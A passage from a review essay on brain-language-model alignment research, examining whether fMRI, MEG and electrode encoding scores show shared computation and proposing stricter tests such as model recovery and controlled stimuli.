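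The Pereira and Blank results need rechecking with contiguous splits. Some of the scores are also suspiciously high. LLaMA-33B scored 0.426 on the Pereira data, above the estimated noise ceiling of 0.359, and T5-XXL scored 0.297 on the Blank data, above the ceiling of 0.210. The researchers concluded that the field needs better ceilings, but shuffled splits could also push scores above the ceiling.

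The Harry Potter analysis is more trustworthy because it held out whole scanner runs, trimmed their ends and gave every model the same 40 predictors. On those recordings, no tuned model's score differed from its original's by more than 0.011, and the LLaMA scores hardly changed.

The same study reported that a model's match with the brain correlated at 0.95 with the logarithm of its size and at 0.81 with its score on a broad test of world knowledge. Larger models also score higher on such tests, so these correlations cannot show which property matters. On the Harry Potter data, the LLaMA models' brain-match scores fell with size, from 0.118 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.109 for the 33-billion-parameter one.

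Other groups disagree about instruction tuning. According to López-Cardona and colleagues, Lei and colleagues found that tuned models did better than the originals on *The Little Prince*, while Changjiang Gao and colleagues compared models of equal size and found no significant benefit in recordings of people reading text.

### How the match changes during training

Researchers can also score one model repeatedly as it learns, which keeps its architecture and width constant. López-Cardona and colleagues describe work by Antonello and Cheng in which the model's match to brain recordings rose during training, as the middle layers developed richer, higher-dimensional representations. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-2 models came close to their best match after about 100 million words, and that the match did not improve further as next-word prediction did. But that study used shuffled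 splits of the Pereira data, so it is uncertain when the match stops improving.

Such a plateau would make sense if the language network deals mainly with the form of language. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, cite a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues in support of this view. Once a model had mastered grammar and vocabulary, further training in facts and reasoning would then do little to improve its predictions, at least in those regions. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Aw and colleagues' emphasis on world knowledge, unless world knowledge was a proxy for model size.

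### Training language and language family

Guo and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, which share an architecture and a size but were trained on different mixtures of languages. About 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's training text was English, and about 55% of Baichuan2-7B's was Chinese. They scored these and five other models on brain recordings of English, Chinese and French speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. The table gives the scores of four of the seven models as a share of the noise ceiling.

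| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R Large (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium (English only) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

Each of the first two models did best with people listening to its main training language, so English has no special advantage. The model in the last row, trained only on English, still reached about a third of the ceiling for Chinese speech, though word rate probably explains a good part of that score.

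The researchers also measured how far apart the languages are by counting the grammatical features on which they differ. Greater distance was associated with lower scores even after they allowed for the training mixture, but three languages provide only three distances, and each group of listeners was scanned at a different institution. Baichuan2 does not fit the pattern, because it matched the English listeners better than the French ones even though Chinese is slightly closer to French by this measure.

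Absolute scores also differ widely between studies of the same recordings. Guo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.213 for LLaMA-2-7B in the English listeners, whereas Yang and colleagues got network averages no higher than 0.038 from multilingual BERT. Guo and colleagues looked only at language regions, which must account for some of the gap.

### Do deeper layers match higher brain regions?

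Several earlier studies reported that early layers best predict regions close to sensory input and that deeper layers best predict regions that combine information over longer stretches. Yang and colleagues found no such progression in English, Mandarin or French. The best layer for each region was fairly stable when they resampled the listeners within a language, but a region's stability in one language was almost unrelated to its stability in another (r between 0.001 and 0.022). Early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in occipital regions for French.

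The layers' activations changed steadily with depth, so the layers were not copies of one another. GPT-2 gave a similar result. Mistral-7B showed larger differences between layers in a limited set of regions, but again no orderly progression.

Timing may reveal an order that fMRI blurs, because successive stages of processing can take place in the same region. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* tracks the match between model and brain from the moment each word begins and reports that the order of a model's layers resembles the order of the brain's responses.

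### Models specialised by subject

Sourati and colleagues asked whether making a model an expert on one kind of content would help it predict the brain regions that handle that content. They turned LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B into experts in six areas (sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract) by giving each model an instruction or by fine-tuning it. They ranked the six experts by how well they predicted each region. By chance, the expert matched to a region would rank 3.5 on average.

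The matching experts ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. In the clearest case, LLaMA-3-8B with instructions on the LeBel stories, the matching expert came first or second in every region. Instructions that made the model an expert in irrelevant subjects, such as the anatomy of zebra stripes, had no comparable effect.

Ranks make the effect look larger than it is. In that clearest case, the matching expert's correlation was only about 0.001 higher than the other experts'. The researchers had also tried many settings and kept one that gave good results. Experts with scrambled labels, put through the same search, beat chance by 0.31 ranks on average, compared with 0.55 for the real ones. The difference between real and scrambled experts is statistically reliable, but more than half of the apparent advantage could come from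 the search.

Specialisation left LLaMA's accuracy over the whole brain almost unchanged. Sourati and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from instruction tuning because they averaged over the whole brain, which hides gains in one region when losses elsewhere cancel them out.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Researchers need a model's activations to compute an encoding score, so they can test only models whose weights are public or whose developers cooperate. The newest models in these studies include Qwen3-8B and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. The largest is OPT-175B, tested in the 2023 scaling study. It is unknown whether the trends continue in the much more capable models of 2026.

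One dataset is not enough to rank models. In Aw and colleagues' scores, LLaMA-33B scores higher than T5-XXL on the Pereira data (0.426 vs. 0.343) but lower on the Blank data (0.145 vs. 0.297). Some of this reversal may be due to the splits, but a ranking that changes so easily is weak evidence of which model is more like the brain.

Researchers should fix the rules for combining tokens and choosing a layer before they see the scores. The rules should also suit every model in the comparison, and keeping only the last token does not suit them all.

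Comparisons should also use the same number of predictors for each model, or at least account for differences. Researchers can compress every model's activations to the same number of components, and repeat the analysis with several numbers in case heavy compression discards useful information. The scores of untrained copies show how much width contributes without learning. Researchers can also refit the models on half of the recordings. If the scores level off at a smaller model size, the plateau comes from the amount of brain data and would probably shift to larger models with more scanning.

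## What a good match shows about shared computation

Schrimpf and colleagues ranked 43 models because they wanted to learn something about the brain. Their argument, which many later studies repeat in some form, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model's activations predict brain responses to text.
2. Other models predict those responses less well.
3. Therefore the brain computes in the way the best model does.

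Schrimpf and colleagues borrowed this reasoning from research on vision, where networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted activity in the visual cortex better. They described each model as "surely oversimplified and ultimately wrong", so they looked for what the best-fitting models had in common. In their results, those models were good at predicting the next word.

### What a brain and a model might share

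Concluding from a good match that a model and the brain are alike is vague, because they can be alike in several ways. At a minimum, they may carry some of the same information. For example, if a voxel's response and a layer's activations both differ between sentences about music and sentences about skiing, both carry information about the topic, even if they encode it differently.

A stronger claim is that the model and the brain share a representation up to a linear mapping, so that one fixed set of weights turns the model's activations for any sentence into the brain's response. A linear encoding model tests this in only one direction, because the regression can give zero weight to activations that don't help predict the response. It also can't distinguish some ways of arranging the same information. Suppose one model stores a sentence's length *L* and a topic score *T*, and another stores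 *L* + *T* and *L* − *T*. Ordinary least squares makes the same predictions from either pair, because *L* is half the sum of the second pair and *T* is half their difference.

Two systems share an algorithm if they go through the same steps. One program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Their answers correlate perfectly, but only the first needs more steps as *n* grows. A brain and a model might also share an objective, the goal that learning has shaped them to meet, such as predicting the next word. Systems with the same objective can use different algorithms, and systems with different objectives can end up with similar representations.

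An encoding score is direct evidence only about information and linear representation. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. That is a claim about the system's objective, so it needs further argument.

### The two premises

The first premise holds only in a weaker form. GPT2-XL still predicts brain responses when researchers hold out whole passages, but sentence length, position and static embeddings account for most of its success.

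Vision research, which supplied the template for the argument, offers a clear example of a good score that comes from the wrong features. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, reanalysed recordings that Brain-Score uses to rank models of object recognition. The recordings come from macaques that had looked at objects on random backgrounds, and were made in inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. After fitting the usual regression, Malhotra and Bowers tested it on 168 pairs of images, giving the network either the image the monkey had seen or the same object in the same pose on a different background. Changing the background cut the scores by more than half, though it should have made little difference if they reflected object recognition.

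The second premise is less secure. Contextual representations reliably beat static embeddings, but the order among contextual models changes with the split, the dataset and the method of combining tokens. Ranking first also means little unless the procedure would rank the right model first whenever it is among the candidates. Model-recovery tests check this on artificial data generated from one of the candidates. Gao, Chen and colleagues used similar simulations to compare regression with RSA.

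In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), Han and colleagues replaced brain recordings with activations from known vision networks. Linear encoding models and other common measures varied a good deal in how well they identified the right network, depending partly on the images.

In a much larger test, the 2025 vision study *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 models to 4.5 million human judgments about which object in a group was the odd one out. The researchers then generated artificial judgments from each model in turn and refitted all 20 to them. The model that had generated the judgments fit best more often as the data grew, but the rate of correct identification levelled off below 80%, even with millions of judgments. The researchers traced the errors mainly to the linear mapping, which changes how similar the objects are to one another in a model's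 representation.

Guessing among 20 models would succeed 5% of the time, so the procedure does provide information about which model is right. But the test conditions were more favourable than those with brain data. The Pereira data have 627 sentences rather than millions of judgments, and nobody thinks the brain's true algorithm is among the language models being compared.

*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, a 2024 position paper, describes a case in which the models that best predicted neural activity disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit. The paper argues that this happens because linear regression favours certain kinds of features whether or not they resemble the brain's, so researchers who search for the highest score mostly rediscover what regression favours. It calls this an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that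 a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it.

### Arguing backwards from a match

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises hold. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) shows this by rewriting typical claims in formal logic. Researchers seem to use the rule "if a model correlates with brain data, the model does what the brain does". Given that rule and a correlation, the conclusion would follow validly.

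But Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes the rule, because researchers ignore its other consequence. If the rule were true, a model that does not do what people do could not correlate with human data. Image-recognition networks often agree with people about photographs, yet they can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the image that people cannot see. Researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjusting, not that the earlier agreement was never there.

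A model that does what the brain does will plausibly correlate with brain data, but concluding from the correlation that the model does what the brain does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two identical-looking clocks, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the right time, but nobody could learn how the gears work by opening the digital one. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

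This objection rules out a proof, but few scientists claim to have one. A match can still count as evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | shared computation) / P(match | no shared computation)

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before any comparison, that a model and the brain share a computation. If a match has a 95% chance of occurring when the computation is shared and an 80% chance when it is not, finding a match raises the probability of shared computation only to 54%. If the chances are 80% and 10%, a match raises it to 89%. The dispute is therefore about how easily a model can match the brain without computing as the brain does.

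### Features that are good for many tasks

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that a good match can very easily arise without shared computation. They recorded five people listening to about five hours of podcast stories and scored 97 representations of the text. These included static embeddings, layers of GPT-2, BERT and other language models, features for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and layers of translation networks. Encoding scores correlated at 0.847 with how well a representation predicted the next word. This agrees with the pattern Schrimpf and colleagues reported, and here the regression was tested on a story that was not used to fit it.

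They then measured each representation's generality, meaning how well it predicts the other 96. To keep wide representations from scoring higher just because of their size, they compressed what each one captures into 20 numbers and predicted from those. Generality correlated with encoding scores at 0.864, not significantly different from 0.847.

Their third measure was deliberately implausible as a goal for the brain. They took a layer from a network that translates English into German and measured how well each representation predicted it. This measure's correlation with encoding scores was 0.780. By the original reasoning, the listeners' brains would be optimised for translation into German, a language none of them spoke fluently. The simpler explanation is that a representation that captures grammar, topic and reference helps with predicting words, translating them and predicting a listener's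 brain activity.

Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of GPT-2, whose later layers are better at predicting the next word. If some part of the brain represents its own guess about the next word, the last layer should explain some activity there that the other layers do not. In the 12-layer version, the ninth layer predicted brain activity best, and the twelfth explained no significant additional variance anywhere in the cortex.

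Neither result is decisive. The 97 representations amount to far fewer than 97 independent cases, because many are layers of the same few networks, and GPT-2's layers scored highest on every measure. The brain may also predict meanings instead of words, or make predictions too brief for fMRI to detect. Antonello and Huth accept these possibilities, but answer that proponents of "conceptual" prediction need to specify which measurements would count against their theory. They claim only that encoding scores don't support predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors, because the scores would probably look the same if the theory were false.

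### Looking for predictions before the word arrives

More direct evidence would be a trace of a word in the brain before the person hears it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) reported such a trace in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers predicted each electrode's activity from a word's vector, with a separate regression for each moment from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. GloVe vectors predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

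A word's vector might predict the response to the words before it only because neighbouring words are related. Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They replaced GloVe with a random vector for each word, removed repeated pairs of words, and added the previous word's vector to the regression. The upcoming word's vector still predicted activity. When GPT-2 guessed a word wrongly, the vector of its guess was a good predictor of activity before the word, but afterwards the activity matched the word the patients heard.

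People can predict words when asked to. In a separate experiment, volunteers guessed the podcast's next word correctly 28% of the time, and GPT-2's probabilities correlated closely with their success (r = 0.79). The question is whether the electrode recordings show that people also predict words unprompted.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, doubt that a match with brain activity before a word begins shows the brain predicting that word. They first reproduced the main effects in MEG recordings, where a word's vector predicted activity before the word began, and did so better when the word was predictable. They then replaced the brain signal with the word vectors themselves, and then with the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything, and repeated the analysis. Both effects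 appeared again, except that in one dataset the sound before predictable words was no easier to predict than the sound before other words.

Even random word vectors can predict brain activity from before a word's onset. If "Holmes" usually follows "Sherlock", a regression can learn to associate the vector for "Holmes" with the sound of "Sherlock" or the brain's response to it. The upcoming word still predicted the earlier sound after repeated word pairs were removed and the information shared by neighbouring words was subtracted. *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, a 2024 paper, also concludes that encoding before a word's onset in natural listening does not show that the brain has activated the word in advance.

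The same problem probably affects GPT-2's wrong guesses, although they look like stronger evidence. GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess is related to what the listener has just heard, whether or not the listener guessed the same thing. Goldstein and colleagues also found that brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word begins rises with how surprising the word is. Schönmann and colleagues note that such effects may reflect the difficulty of fitting a word into its sentence, which does not require the listener to have predicted anything.

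Antonello's 2026 commentary, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, describes the two explanations as a "mirage" pathway and a predictive one. Current encoding analyses cannot tell them apart. The brain may still predict words, but the evidence would be almost as likely if it did not.

Goldstein and colleagues argue that language models and the brain share principles (predicting the next word, registering surprise, and representing words in context) rather than an algorithm. They say that the brain probably implements these principles differently. For example, a transformer processes many words in parallel, whereas a listener receives them one at a time.

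### Choosing sentences that drive the language network

The strongest evidence for the models comes from an experiment that used one to make new predictions. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They averaged the responses across the left-hemisphere language network and across people to get one number per sentence, then fitted a ridge regression to predict that number from the activations in a middle layer of GPT2-XL.

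They then used the regression to predict responses to about 1.8 million other sentences and picked the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest. The high group included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and the low group "We were sitting on the couch." In three new people, responses to the high group were 85.7% above those to ordinary sentences, and responses to the low group were 97.5% below. In four more people, who saw the sentences in blocks of one type, the differences were smaller (12.9% above and 56.6% below) but in the same direction.

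This design avoids most of the problems with ordinary encoding scores, because both the sentences and the people were new. Predicted and recorded responses to individual sentences correlated at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences and 0.30 across the ordinary ones. The researchers estimate that a perfect model would have reached 0.62 and 0.39. Their estimate assumes that the true responses vary only as much as the ridge regression's predictions do. Ridge predictions tend to vary too little, so a perfect model may have scored higher than they estimate.

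The experiment also helps to show what the regression had learned. Sentences to which GPT2-XL assigned low probability drew stronger responses (r = −0.30 between log probability and response among the ordinary sentences), as did sentences that people rated ungrammatical or implausible. Ratings of how common a sentence seemed correlated more strongly with the response, at −0.41. These correlations are not directly comparable with the regression's 0.30, because they use responses averaged over ten people, including those whose data trained the regression. But they suggest that a simple rule such as "choose odd sentences" might have worked nearly as well as a regression on 1,600 activations.

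A single number per sentence also shows only how active the brain's language network is, not what it represents. The encoding model predicted responses to held-out sentences about as well when the researchers replaced GPT2-XL with BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, so the result does not favour a next-word objective. Tuckute and colleagues controlled brain activity, as they say, but by changing the text rather than intervening on the brain's mechanism. Predicting a response does not require understanding the mechanism that produces it, just as someone who understood only the face of Guest and Martin's clock could predict when it would strike.

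### Meaning across pictures, words and languages

Other studies support a more modest claim, that models and brains share information about meaning. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, went back to Pereira's experiment 1, in which people saw each of 180 concepts in sentences, with pictures and in word clouds. For each voxel, they averaged the responses to every concept within each format, which gave three lists of 180 numbers, and calculated

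C = ⅓ [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, clouds) + r(clouds, pictures)]

A voxel has a high C if, for example, it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats. The most consistent voxels clustered in three areas of the left hemisphere, one of them in a region involved in vision.

Ryskina and colleagues compared 15 models, some trained only on text and others on text and images, with activity in these areas. All 15 matched the brain data significantly, and they predicted consistent voxels better, even in places that respond only weakly to sentences.

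Some of this relationship could arise without shared meaning. A noisy voxel cannot respond consistently to anything, so C partly measures reliability, and any model predicts reliable voxels better. The cross-validation may also contribute. If some of the stimuli for "bird" are in the training data and others are in the test data, the regression can learn the average response to "bird" and reuse it, without capturing how birds relate to other concepts. This would work best in voxels with a high C. Representational similarity analysis, which has no weights to fit, also found a significant match, and the match grew when the researchers combined text and pictures. Shared conceptual information is therefore the more likely explanation for at least part of the result.

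In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) tested whether the match carries over between languages. English, Chinese and French speakers listened to the same story, each group in its own language. Language models trained on entirely different languages had similar representations, especially in their middle layers. Encoding models fitted to listeners of one language also predicted the brain activity of people listening in another. This worked across high-level language regions and the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest and when people follow a story.

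The three versions differ in sounds, word order and vocabulary, so the predictions must depend on something that translation preserves, and meaning is the natural candidate. But translation also preserves the order of events and roughly how far into the recording each one occurs, so a slow drift common to all the listeners could carry over too. Shared meaning doesn't explain the whole match either, since Guo and colleagues found that models score much higher with listeners of the models' main training language.

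Neither study shows that brains and models work out meaning in the same way. Different processes can produce the same result, as when a French reader and a bilingual dictionary both connect "oiseau" with "bird".

### Evidence about the order of steps

Evidence that a model and the brain share an algorithm has to concern the steps of the computation. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, a 2025 study, used the layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 to predict electrical activity in Broca's area, a frontal language region, at different times around each word. Deeper layers corresponded to later activity, which the study presents as evidence that the models and the brain share a sequence of computations.

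If later model layers best match later brain activity, that is stronger evidence of shared computation than an ordinary encoding score, because an arbitrary set of useful features would have no reason to appear in the right order. But a model's early layers mostly represent the current word, while its late layers carry more information about the next one. A brain that only registered each word as it arrived might therefore match late layers at later times, because the next word arrives later. The order is evidence of a shared algorithm only to the extent that researchers can exclude this explanation.

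*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* gives a different argument for a deeper correspondence between model and brain, based on its finding that language voxels rely disproportionately on Gemma's most general features. But Antonello and Huth's account predicts the same finding, since general features are useful for almost any language task.

### A stricter standard of evidence

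Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, turns these doubts into a test with four requirements. Jia's subtitle is "Prediction Scores Are Not Enough", and a model has to do the following:

- predict held-out recordings better than simple features and better than the strongest of several controls, such as activations shifted in time
- reproduce the pattern of relations among brain areas, not just the activity of each area separately
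- lose accuracy selectively when researchers remove one kind of information, so that removing syntactic boundaries, for example, mainly harms predictions of the responses to those boundaries
- come close to the agreement between one set of brain recordings and another.

A model must meet all four requirements, however high its prediction score, and the result must hold up across participants and recording sessions. Jia applied the test to six small models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, using two sets of electrode recordings and one of MEG. None of the 146 final comparisons met any of the requirements.

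Looser criteria would have produced many positive findings. Before Jia subtracted the best control, 1,224 of the 2,304 comparisons of relations among brain areas showed a positive similarity between model and brain. About half would do so by chance if similarities varied evenly around zero.

The relational test can detect a real effect. It found a signal that Jia had planted in simulated data, and one recording from the Brain Treebank, a collection made while patients watched films, passed when used as a model of another. In the podcast recordings, however, even one person's brain failed the test as a model of another's, so we can conclude very little from a language model's failure on those recordings.

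The main weakness is at the first step, where the models' raw correlation with the recordings was positive in only 35 of 414 comparisons, so the later tests had hardly any prediction to explain. Also, 134 of the 146 final verdicts come from the MEG data, where Jia's other study also found no reliable prediction. The result is therefore weak evidence about GPT2-XL in the language network, where prediction is modest but real. Jia accepts that the negative result applies only to these models and data, and that strict controls can remove some genuine responses to language.

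Jia's standard for future work is more useful than the verdict. Jia asks for larger and more varied models, repeated recordings of the same people, and experiments that manipulate one mechanism at a time, with predictions registered beforehand.

### Tests that could tell accident from correspondence

A test is most informative when a model without the brain's computation would probably fail it. Passive controls like Schönmann and colleagues' are the easiest to run. Researchers can run the same analysis on a system known to lack a property, such as random word vectors or the sound of the speech, before crediting the brain with that property. If the effect appears there too, it is not evidence that the brain has the property.

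Model-recovery tests would show whether to trust a ranking of language models. Researchers could treat one layer of BERT as an artificial brain, generate its responses to the Pereira sentences, and add noise until the noise ceiling falls to that of the real recordings. If the usual procedure then ranks GPT2-XL above BERT, the same ranking on real brains would not be evidence that GPT2-XL is more like the brain. Jia's use of one brain as a model of another complements these tests, because a language model should not have to pass a test that a human brain fails.

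Experiments can also distinguish between rival explanations. Malhotra and Bowers recommend manipulating the stimuli instead of relying on natural variation, in which many features vary together. Researchers could adapt Tuckute and colleagues' search through 1.8 million sentences to find those on which two models' predictions differ most, rather than those with the strongest predicted response. The models would have similar scores but different objectives, such as GPT-2 and a translation network. Scanning new people with those sentences would show which model, if either, predicts brain responses better. Comparing a language model with a simple surprisal rule in the same way would show whether the model's activations add anything beyond picking out odd sentences.

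If a match counts as evidence for shared computation, a mismatch has to count against it. Guest and Martin use the example of a panda image that a network misclassifies as a gibbon to criticize researchers for treating a match as support for a model but a mismatch as a reason to adjust it. A match is much stronger evidence if researchers state in advance which mismatch would make them abandon the claim.

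None of these experiments manipulates the brain directly, and claims about the brain's objective may require an experiment that does. Antonello's commentary calls for experiments that test causes, since encoding models only measure correlation. Antonello and Huth suggest that finding a naturally occurring neural circuit that encodes prediction as a goal of language learning would be strong evidence for such a claim, but they doubt anyone can find convincing proof without direct access to the circuits that process language.
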